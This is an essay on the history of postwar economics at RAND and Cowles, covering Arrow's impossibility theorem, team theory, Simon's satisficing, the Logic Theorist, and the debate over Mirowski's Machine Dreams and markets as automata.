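Arrow spent the summer of 1948 at RAND, where the staff were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The theory gave each country a utility function. According to *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987), Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, asked Arrow what that could mean, since a country is not a person. Arrow answered that the economist Abram Bergson had dealt with this with a "social welfare function", and Helmer asked him to write an explanation.

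Arrow began with majority voting, which he already knew could go wrong. He had come across the problem as a student, when he tried to work out how the shareholders of a firm would choose between investments, and had thought it merely a nuisance. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published in 1950, gives an example suited to RAND. Three voters rank three policies:

| | First | Second | Third |
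|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | disarmament | cold war | hot war |
| Voter 2 | cold war | hot war | disarmament |
| Voter 3 | hot war | disarmament | cold war |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war. Voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war. But voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

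Arrow tried other voting rules and they failed too. He found the general proof on a night when he could not sleep, and his RAND paper is dated 26 September 1948. The proof concerns any rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for society, and it imposes five conditions:

1. The rule works for a wide range of individual rankings.
2. If an option rises in some people's rankings and falls in nobody's, it does not fall in society's.
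3. Society's choice between two options depends only on how individuals rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. No social preference is fixed in advance, whatever people want.
5. No individual is a dictator, whose preferences always become society's.

Arrow also required society's ranking to be complete and consistent, like a rational person's. With three or more options, no rule meets all these requirements.

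Arrow gives the proof for two people and three options, *x*, *y* and *z*. The conditions imply that society prefers whatever both people prefer. Suppose person 1 gets her way on *x* against *y* when person 2 disagrees. Let her rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, while he ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. Society prefers *x* to *y*, because she gets her way, and *y* to *z*, because they agree. To be consistent, it must prefer *x* to *z*, although only she does. By condition 3, she therefore gets her way on *x* against *z* whatever they think of *y*. Repeating the step for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

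So neither person can ever prevail, and society must be indifferent whenever they disagree. But suppose she ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z* and he ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Society prefers *x* to *y*, because they agree, and is indifferent between *y* and *z*, because they disagree. It must then prefer *x* to *z*. But they disagree about *x* and *z*, so society must also be indifferent between those two options, which is a contradiction.

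Arrow first called this an impossibility theorem, but Koopmans found the name too pessimistic and persuaded him to change it to "possibility theorem". The work was not secret, so RAND could give the theorem to the philosopher W. V. Quine in the summer of 1949 to keep him busy while he waited for his security clearance.

Not every vote ends in a cycle, but the theorem shows that no rule based on rankings alone can guarantee to avoid one without breaking another condition. Arrow relaxed the first condition. Suppose voters can place the options on a line from left to right, and each likes an option less the further it lies to either side of her favourite. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle then beats every other option. Arrow worked this out at Cowles after a lunchtime conversation about political parties, but then found that Duncan Black had just published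 it.

Many critics would drop the third condition instead. It rules out the points system that clubs often use. Suppose each voter gives four candidates 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of preference. Two voters rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Candidate *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If the first two voters now move *y* below *z*, then *z* also gets 10 points and ties for first place, although no voter has changed their mind about *x* and *z*. Arrow considered this a defect. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition an unfortunate idea and blames it on the logical positivism of the time, which held that untestable claims are meaningless. On that view, it was meaningless to ask whether one person wants something more than another person does. Yet a voter who ranks several candidates between *x* and *z* probably does care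 more about the difference than one who ranks *x* and *z* consecutively.

Arrow told Kelly that the condition had seemed natural, and that he might have been more disturbed if he had known how much depended on it. Rankings do leave out something important, as the critics say, but the number of candidates between two others is a poor measure of how much a voter cares, since it depends on who is standing. A better rule would need to compare welfare between people, which Marschak's utilities do not allow because each person's scale has an arbitrary unit. So the economics of 1948 had no good answer to Helmer's question, because a country's citizens may all be rational without the country having a utility function.

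### Teams and the value of a message

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) presents the team as a first step towards a theory of organisations. He simplifies the problem by assuming that the members of a team share a goal, though they know different things and control different actions. He credits the Office of Naval Research with encouraging such work. Marschak developed the theory with Roy Radner, and they published a book on it in 1972.

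The theory can be used to calculate what information is worth. Suppose tomorrow's weather is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a firm earns 10 if it prepares for the right weather and nothing otherwise. It earns 5 on average without a forecast and 10 with a perfect one, so a perfect forecast is worth 5. A forecast that is right 80% of the time raises the average to 8, so it is worth 3. Now suppose that two departments must both prepare correctly for the firm to earn anything. Without a forecast, they should agree to prepare for the same weather, which earns 5 on average. A perfect forecast adds 5 if both departments receive it, but nothing if only one does, because the other will still be wrong half the time.

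A team chooses in advance a rule for each member that specifies what to do for each thing the member might learn. The best set of rules gives the highest expected payoff. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, works through a case in which several managers each know only the supply of their own resource. They need equal amounts of all the resources to make a joint product, and each resource also has a less valuable use elsewhere. Arrow shows that each manager should deliver everything up to a fixed limit and put the rest to the other use.

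Suppose two managers each have a supply that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tons. One ton from each manager, combined, makes a product worth 1, and a ton used elsewhere is worth ¼. The best limit on what each manager delivers for the product is 50 tons. Raising the limit by a ton would add 1 to the product's value if both managers had more than 50 tons, which has a probability of ¼, so the expected gain is ¼. It would also take a ton from the other use for each manager who had more than 50. On average one of the two does, so the expected loss is also ¼. With this limit the team earns about 35.4 on average. If the managers could tell each other their supplies, they would deliver equal amounts and earn about 41.7, so a telephone line between them is worth up to 6.25.

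This partly answers Hayek's objection to planning, since nobody has to collect all the knowledge in one place. But somebody still has to know how likely each supply is and calculate everyone's rule, which can be extremely difficult. Radner found a convenient special case. When the uncertain quantities follow the normal distribution and the costs are quadratic, each member's best action is a linear function of what the member observes. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. The theory also leaves out the conflicts of interest that managers spend much of their time on.

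### Simon's alternative

Simon had studied how public officials make decisions before he met the Cowles economists. He was only a consultant at Cowles, but he took a full part in its discussions, and Arrow thanked him for his help with the book on social choice. Dimand and Rivot see a strand of what later became behavioural economics in his work there, and note that Friedman's group defended rational choice against him.

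Simon published "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" in 1955. He wrote the first draft as a consultant to RAND and developed it at Cowles under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, so the same sponsors paid for both the theory of rational choice and the best-known attack on it. He argued that people lack the information and computing ability to list all their options, attach probabilities to the outcomes and find the best. Instead they look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. They raise their standard if good options are easy to find and lower it if they aren't. Simon later named this "satisficing". His general term for choice within such limits was "bounded rationality".

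Suppose a woman selling her house decides to accept any offer of at least $200,000. She receives offers of $190,000 and then $205,000, and takes the second. The next offer would have been $240,000, but she never finds out. She does not have to estimate any probabilities or decide how many offers to wait for. If she also cares about the date of the sale, she can set a minimum standard for that too, without working out what a week's delay is worth in money.

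Economists replied that she is still optimising, once we count the cost of searching. George Stigler, a close ally of Friedman, analysed search this way in 1961. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from $150,000 to $250,000, and each week of waiting costs $2,000. If she holds out for *r* thousand dollars, the next offer exceeds that with probability (250 − *r*)/100, and by (250 − *r*)/2 on average when it does. The product of the two is her expected gain from waiting another week, and it equals the $2,000 cost when *r* = 230. So an optimiser also accepts the first offer that is good enough, and the theory explains why that means at least $230,000 here.

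But this seller has a harder problem than the one she started with. She must know the range of offers and how likely each is, then solve an equation to find when to stop. If she does not know the range, she also learns about later offers from each one she receives, and the best rule becomes much more complicated. Working it out takes time, so she should first decide how much time to spend on it, but making that decision also takes time, and the calculation has no natural end. Simon restated his case in "Theories of bounded rationality", an essay in *Decision and organization*, the volume that colleagues put together in Marschak's honour.

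Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not people make the calculations it describes. That is a fair defence where people repeat a decision often and soon learn from their mistakes, but it is weaker for decisions like selling a house, which most people do only a few times in their lives. But Simon's model needs an account of where the standard of "good enough" comes from. Without one, an economist can explain almost any choice afterwards by picking a suitable standard, whereas Stigler's approach at least specifies what that standard should be.

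### The Logic Theorist

Simon met Allen Newell at RAND. Newell worked in a laboratory where air-defence crews practised on simulated radar tracks, and he had used a calculating machine to print the maps for these exercises. Both men saw that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. Simon, Newell and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in logic. It ran on RAND's computer, the Johnniac, in 1956.

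The three men gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Trying every possible chain of deductions would have taken far too long, so the program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would match its target after a change of variables. If it found none, it looked for a statement of the form "if A, then the target" and tried to prove A. It gave priority to statements that resembled the target, and it stopped at the first proof it found, without looking for a shorter one.

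The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in less than a minute each. One of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. These results were good evidence that a selective search can solve problems that seem to need intelligence, but they did not prove that people think in the same way. The program also gave Simon's ideas about choice a precise form that others could test.

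Selective search was also not the best way to prove these theorems. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that used a systematic method to prove all of the more than 200 theorems in this part of the *Principia* in about three minutes of computing. Wang could do this because the theorems were short and this simple branch of logic has a mechanical test for every statement, which is quick for short ones, but people have no such test for choosing a career or running a firm.

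## Mirowski's Machine Dreams and its critics

Simon and Newell regarded the mind and the computer as two examples of a system that processes symbols. The historian Philip Mirowski calls fields built on ideas of this kind, such as artificial intelligence, operations research and game theory, "cyborg sciences". Kieran Healy, in *Philip Mirowski's Machine Dreams*, lists the features Mirowski ascribes to them. The computer is both their main tool and their main metaphor. They blur the line between people and machines, and between a thing and its simulation. They take their notions of order and disorder from the physics of heat, and they treat information as something physical.

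In *Machine Dreams*, Mirowski argues that economists met these sciences through military work, took the parts that fitted general equilibrium theory and avoided the rest. He thinks they chose badly. Most reviewers respected his research, which draws on more than 20 archives. Field (2003), in *Mirowski's Machine Dreams*, called it "serious scholarship" with "unresolved tensions", and Warren Samuels (2002) described the book as "a theory of the entire postwar period". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie also admired it in the London Review of Books, but warned that it sometimes reads as "Whig history with the assessments swapped", in which the past leads steadily to a present that is a mistake. The book's main claims are largely independent of one another, and some are much stronger than others.

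### From games to automata

Mirowski divides von Neumann's career into three phases. Von Neumann began in pure mathematics, then produced his growth model and, with Morgenstern, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In his last decade he worked on computers and on a general theory of automata, abstract machines that move between states by fixed rules as they read inputs. Mirowski claims that economists should have followed von Neumann into this last phase but did not.

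Game theory started from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a bomber can attack a large base worth 3 or a small one worth 1, and the defender has enough fighters to protect only one. An attack on a protected base achieves nothing. If the defender protects the large base with probability ¾, the bomber can expect ¼ × 3 = ¾ from attacking the large base and ¾ × 1 = ¾ from the small one. The bomber can also guarantee an average of ¾ by attacking the large base with probability ¼. So ¾ is the value of the game, and neither side can do better against a competent opponent. The theorem shows that every such game with finitely many strategies has a value.

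David Blackwell and other mathematicians at RAND used game theory to study duels, in which two fighter planes approach each other with one shot each. If a pilot sees his opponent fire and miss, he can wait until he is certain to hit. With equally good aim, both should therefore fire when the chance of a hit reaches one half. Until then, a pilot does better if his opponent shoots first, but after that he does better to shoot first himself.

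In most conflicts, however, both sides can gain or lose together. In 1950 the Princeton mathematician John Nash, who also worked at RAND, offered a solution for these games too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and Nash proved that every finite game has one if players may choose their strategies at random. Von Neumann was unimpressed. Paul Ormerod's *These agents aren't rational* (Times Higher Education, 2003) repeats the story that he called the result trivial, "just a fixed point theorem".

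RAND tested Nash's idea almost at once, with a game that later became famous as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets 5. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to refuse, although both would earn more if they cooperated. An economist and a mathematician played a version of this game 100 times in 1950, and Ormerod reports that they played the equilibrium in less than a quarter of the rounds. In another test, RAND secretaries could take a fixed prize or share a larger sum with a colleague. They divided the money by what seemed fair, and almost never as Nash's theory prescribed. Nash objected that 100 rounds against the same opponent make up one long game, in which a player can gain by keeping the other's goodwill.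 His objection is a fair criticism of the first experiment but does not apply to the one with the secretaries.

Mirowski blames Nash for leading economics astray and calls the Nash equilibrium "terminal paranoia". He believes von Neumann came to see automata theory as a replacement for game theory. A strategy would become a stored program, and nobody would have to assume that the players can list every strategy in advance. David Gordon replies in *Games Economists Play* (The Mises Review, 2002) that Mirowski has no evidence that von Neumann wanted economists to make this change.

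Von Neumann's own lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, supports Gordon. It compares computers with nervous systems and explains how a machine could reproduce. One part of the machine builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another part copies instructions. When the machine receives the instructions for building itself, it builds a second machine, copies the instructions and puts the copy inside the new machine. The theory is about organisms and computers, and it was Mirowski who extended it to markets.

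Economists did not follow von Neumann, whatever he wanted from them. Düppe and Weintraub note that by 1947 he was warning that mathematics grows dull when it loses touch with scientific problems, just as Cowles was moving closer to pure mathematics. They also blame the success of linear programming for economists' neglect of game theory. Because the mathematics of linear programming overlapped with that of two-person games, operations research textbooks treated the two as one subject, and economics textbooks left games out almost entirely. Von Neumann told Morgenstern that Samuelson would not absorb game theory even in 30 years. He was about right for the profession as a whole, since game theory spread through the core curriculum only after 1980, in Nash's version.

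### How much RAND influenced Cowles

Mirowski calls RAND "the primary intellectual influence upon the Cowles Commission in the 1950s". His evidence is strongest for the years around 1950. The RAND contract paid for work on resource allocation soon after Koopmans became director, Arrow's theorem began as an answer to a RAND philosopher, and Simon drafted his attack on rational choice as a RAND consultant. Samuelson, who never belonged to Cowles, spent the spring of 1949 at RAND writing about how economic theory could improve linear programming. Healy thinks the evidence supports Mirowski on this point. Economists often turned a military problem into a journal article without mentioning its origin.

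Düppe and Weintraub object that RAND had no interest in the shape of economics as a discipline. If RAND had been the main influence, they argue, its tools would have spread through all the fields its staff worked in, and nobody would have rebuilt economic theory around general equilibrium. They also find the book inconsistent. Mirowski writes that equilibrium theory served to "ward off cyborgs" for decades, so RAND, where the cyborg sciences flourished, can hardly have inspired it.

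Düppe and Weintraub propose pure mathematics instead. Debreu had trained in the style of Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from axioms. One of the group's leaders, André Weil, joined the Chicago mathematics department after the war. Israel Herstein, who held a post in both mathematics and economics there from 1952, became Debreu's first co-author. Düppe and Weintraub list Debreu, Hurwicz, Radner and Stanley Reiter as Cowles economists with no connection to RAND. Debreu later said he did not know which of his colleagues went to RAND in the summer.

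RAND's funding and research problems help to explain what Cowles studied after 1948, but not why economists kept the theorems and dropped the algorithms. The Air Force needed the simplex method most, yet the method ended up in engineering and business schools. When Dantzig organised another conference on programming in 1951, nobody who would later be important to Cowles attended. The influence of pure mathematics explains economists' preference for theorems much better, and also why Debreu could be satisfied with a proof that equilibrium prices exist and no method for finding them. But it does not explain why Koopmans had turned to planning problems, or who paid for the work.

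The two influences are also hard to separate. Herstein wrote a paper on utility theory with John Milnor, who worked at both RAND and Princeton. Mirowski himself gives Bourbaki a large part in the story, and he and Weintraub wrote about Bourbaki together in 1994. Although RAND was indifferent to economics, a sponsor can change a discipline by paying for work on some questions and not others. Still, "primary intellectual influence" means more than funding. For the existence proofs of 1954, the mathematicians have the better claim, although Arrow, Debreu and McKenzie all valued the conference that RAND had paid for.

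### Socialists in the Cold War

According to Düppe and Weintraub, Mirowski insinuates that Cowles's ties to an anti-communist institution corrupted it. They find it "hard to fathom" that left-wing economists such as Marschak and Koopmans, or an unpolitical mathematician such as Debreu, supported capitalism by writing papers on market equilibrium. They add that perhaps these men had "false consciousness".

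Much of Mirowski's argument depends on the Cowles economists' socialism. He traces Cowles's interest in general equilibrium to the debate over socialist planning. Marschak's first article, published in 1923, was a reply to Mises, and Hurwicz and Koopmans later developed their own replies. MacKenzie explains that the group hoped to show that good enough planning could imitate a competitive economy. In Mirowski's account, Cowles then gave up hope of guiding government policy and turned to an abstract theory of rational agents, which suited its military sponsor and was politically safer.

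Mirowski's article on this change, *Cowles Changes Allegiance* (2002), makes a more careful claim than the one his critics attack. He writes that the equations of neoclassical economics have no special affinity with any political position. Walras thought they supported limited state ownership of land, while Hayek at first thought they helped to explain his case against the state. Historians can judge the theory's political leaning only for a particular group at a particular time.

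The evidence suggests that Cowles economists around 1950 were retreating from politics more than converting to free-market views. Left-wing politics carried real risks. Klein, who had left Cowles in 1947, had to testify about his communist past in 1954 and moved from Michigan to Oxford after a dispute over his appointment. Pure mathematics offered some protection. In a 1949 article, Bourbaki asked why mathematics is useful to physicists, engineers and "the manufacturer of atom-bombs", and replied that mathematicians need not answer such questions. Koopmans kept Soviet planning out of the 1949 conference volume, but nothing suggests that he or Marschak had come to prefer free markets. Their work could still serve the Cold War because the Air Force needed better planning methods, whatever the economists believed.

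Mirowski goes too far in presenting Arrow's theorem as a product of the planning debate, in which Cowles treated the market as a computer and democracy as an inferior one. Gordon doubts this, and asks what a problem with voting has to do with the free market. The theorem also counts against Mirowski's reading, because it applies to markets as well as voting.

### A game that no program can win

Mirowski also argues that the fully rational agent runs into limits on what any computer can do. The logician Michael Rabin found an example in 1957, a game with a winning strategy that no program can carry out.

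Ann and Ben play a game using a program that prints whole numbers forever without repeating any. Ann picks a whole number. Ben hears it and picks another. Ann then names a position on the printed list, and she wins if the number in that position is the sum of the two they picked. Otherwise Ben wins. A referee can always settle the result by running the program until it reaches that position.

If there are infinitely many safe numbers, Ben can always win by picking a number that makes the sum safe. But in 1944 the logician Emil Post had shown how to write the printing program so that there are infinitely many safe numbers, yet no program can print infinitely many of them without also printing unsafe ones. If a program could tell Ben what to pick, we could give it 0, 1, 2 and so on as Ann's choices and list the resulting sums. Every sum would be safe, and because no sum is smaller than Ann's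 number, the sums would grow without limit. The list would therefore contain infinitely many safe numbers and no unsafe ones, which Post's construction rules out. So no program can carry out Ben's winning strategy.

The proof depends on there being infinitely many numbers to choose from. If Ann had to pick a number below a million, a table with a million entries could list Ben's replies, and a simple program could look them up. Filling in the table might be extremely hard, but the strategy would be computable. People choosing a house or a pension also have a finite number of options. Their difficulty is the time and information needed to choose well, as Simon had argued without relying on Rabin.

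Economic models do contain infinities, such as goods that people can divide as finely as they like, so results of this kind can apply to them. Mirowski cites Alain Lewis, who proved that under certain conditions no Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) can compute a general equilibrium. Gordon asks why this should matter to a theory that was never meant to provide a computation. Vienneau (2007) quotes a passage from the debate over the book that compares economics with physics. According to the passage, physicists use models that no computer can solve exactly because they are convenient approximations to the world. Economists can do the same, it continues, and should adjust the equilibrium model until it better resembles what real markets do.

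This is a good answer as far as the mathematics goes. Scarf's method finds prices at which markets nearly clear. Those prices may be far from the exact equilibrium, but a real market doesn't need to be exact. The reply also shifts the main subject from equilibrium to how a market reaches its prices, with equilibrium only a rough guide to that process. This is a concession, since Mirowski had been asking for roughly that shift.

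### Markets as machines

Mirowski proposes that economists stop modelling the minds of buyers and sellers and instead study market rules as automata. He and Somefun had already put forward the idea in *Markets as evolving computational entities* (1998).

In an auction where three people call out bids in whole dollars, up to $100, the auctioneer has to remember only the highest bid and who made it. The auction therefore has 300 possible states, plus the one before anybody bids. If Ann leads with $35 and Ben bids $40, the state changes to "Ben, $40". If he bids $30, it stays the same. When the bidding ends, the leader buys at the price he or she bid. A stock exchange needs a more powerful automaton, because the exchange takes offers to buy and sell at any time and must store all those that nobody has accepted. There may be any number of them, so no finite set of states is enough.

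Computer scientists rank automata in the Chomsky hierarchy by the complexity of the languages they can process. Mirowski wants to rank markets the same way. An automaton that can run a stock exchange could also run a simple auction, but the reverse is not true. Economists would then study how markets of different power develop and compete, and would leave people's thinking out of the model.

His favourite evidence comes from Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, who simulated a market with "zero intelligence" traders, programs that named prices at random within a budget limit that kept them from trading at a loss. MacKenzie reports that the market was on average as efficient as one made up of business students. Gode and Sunder concluded that the structure of the market produced this result without any need for rational traders.

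The economist Daniel Friedman (2006), in *Market Theories Evolve, And so Do Markets*, gives reasons for caution. He had shown in 1979 that traders who use money, keep trading and refuse to take a loss will eventually reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This result depends on a small piece of rationality, the refusal to take a loss. Friedman also describes a tournament between trading programs at the Santa Fe Institute, won by a program that waited while others negotiated and then stole the deal at the last moment. As programs like it became more common, their profits fell and the whole market became less efficient, so the traders' behaviour did matter. But Friedman thinks the trick worked only because the tournament separated making an offer from accepting one. It would probably have failed under the rules of an ordinary exchange, which supports Mirowski's view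 that the details of the rules matter.

Few economists adopted the proposal. Holm (2007), in *Markets are more than Bits*, praised the combination of automata theory with market evolution but found some of the ideas hard to justify and others too undeveloped for a research programme. Daniel Friedman agreed with Mirowski that earlier work on market rules had not changed what most economists did. He thought that Arrow and Hurwicz had been interested in how markets operate but that Cowles's doctrine of "institution-free theory" had held them back. In *Inherent Vice* (2010), Mirowski used the approach to describe the financial crisis that began in 2007 as a collapse of complexity. Some sociologists have since taken a similar approach. *Steps toward an Ecology of Markets* (2025) treats markets as sets of rules for exchanging goods and information.

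Economists did start to design markets, but mostly with Nash's game theory. Ken Binmore, who later reviewed *Machine Dreams*, led the team of economists that designed the British government's 2000 sale of mobile phone licences, which raised £22.5 billion. The telecoms boom was then at its height, so the theory does not explain all of that revenue. Still, the tradition Mirowski considers sterile produced a working market on this scale, which is awkward for his argument.

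Market design is a main subject of Mirowski's next history of the period, *The Knowledge We Have Lost in Information* (2017), written with Nik-Khah. They argue that changing ideas about information explain modern microeconomics better than rational choice does. In a passage that Vukutu's *cod bourbakism* (2017) reproduces, they criticise historians who write as if rational choice had "migrated" intact from economics into other fields. Their own account starts from the debate over socialist planning. Liberty Matters' *Knowledge Lost in Information* (2017), an essay sympathetic to Hayek, agrees that this debate inspired much of the early economics of information, including Hurwicz's theory of mechanism design, which studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result.

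*Markets* (Beverungen, Mirowski and colleagues, 2019) summarises how Mirowski and Nik-Khah connect three schools of market design with three stages in Hayek's thought. Hayek first held that knowledge is scattered among many people and that markets communicate it. Later he held that much of it is tacit, so people cannot put it into words. Finally he wrote of knowledge that no individual has and only the market can process. The designers closest to this last view build "smart markets" that calculate for their users. Mirowski and Nik-Khah find this prospect bleak because people would hand over their thinking to systems that a few economists control. Yet in 2002 Mirowski had urged economists to look for computation in markets instead of in people's heads. His two views are consistent only if economists can study a market as a computer without having to trust its answers.
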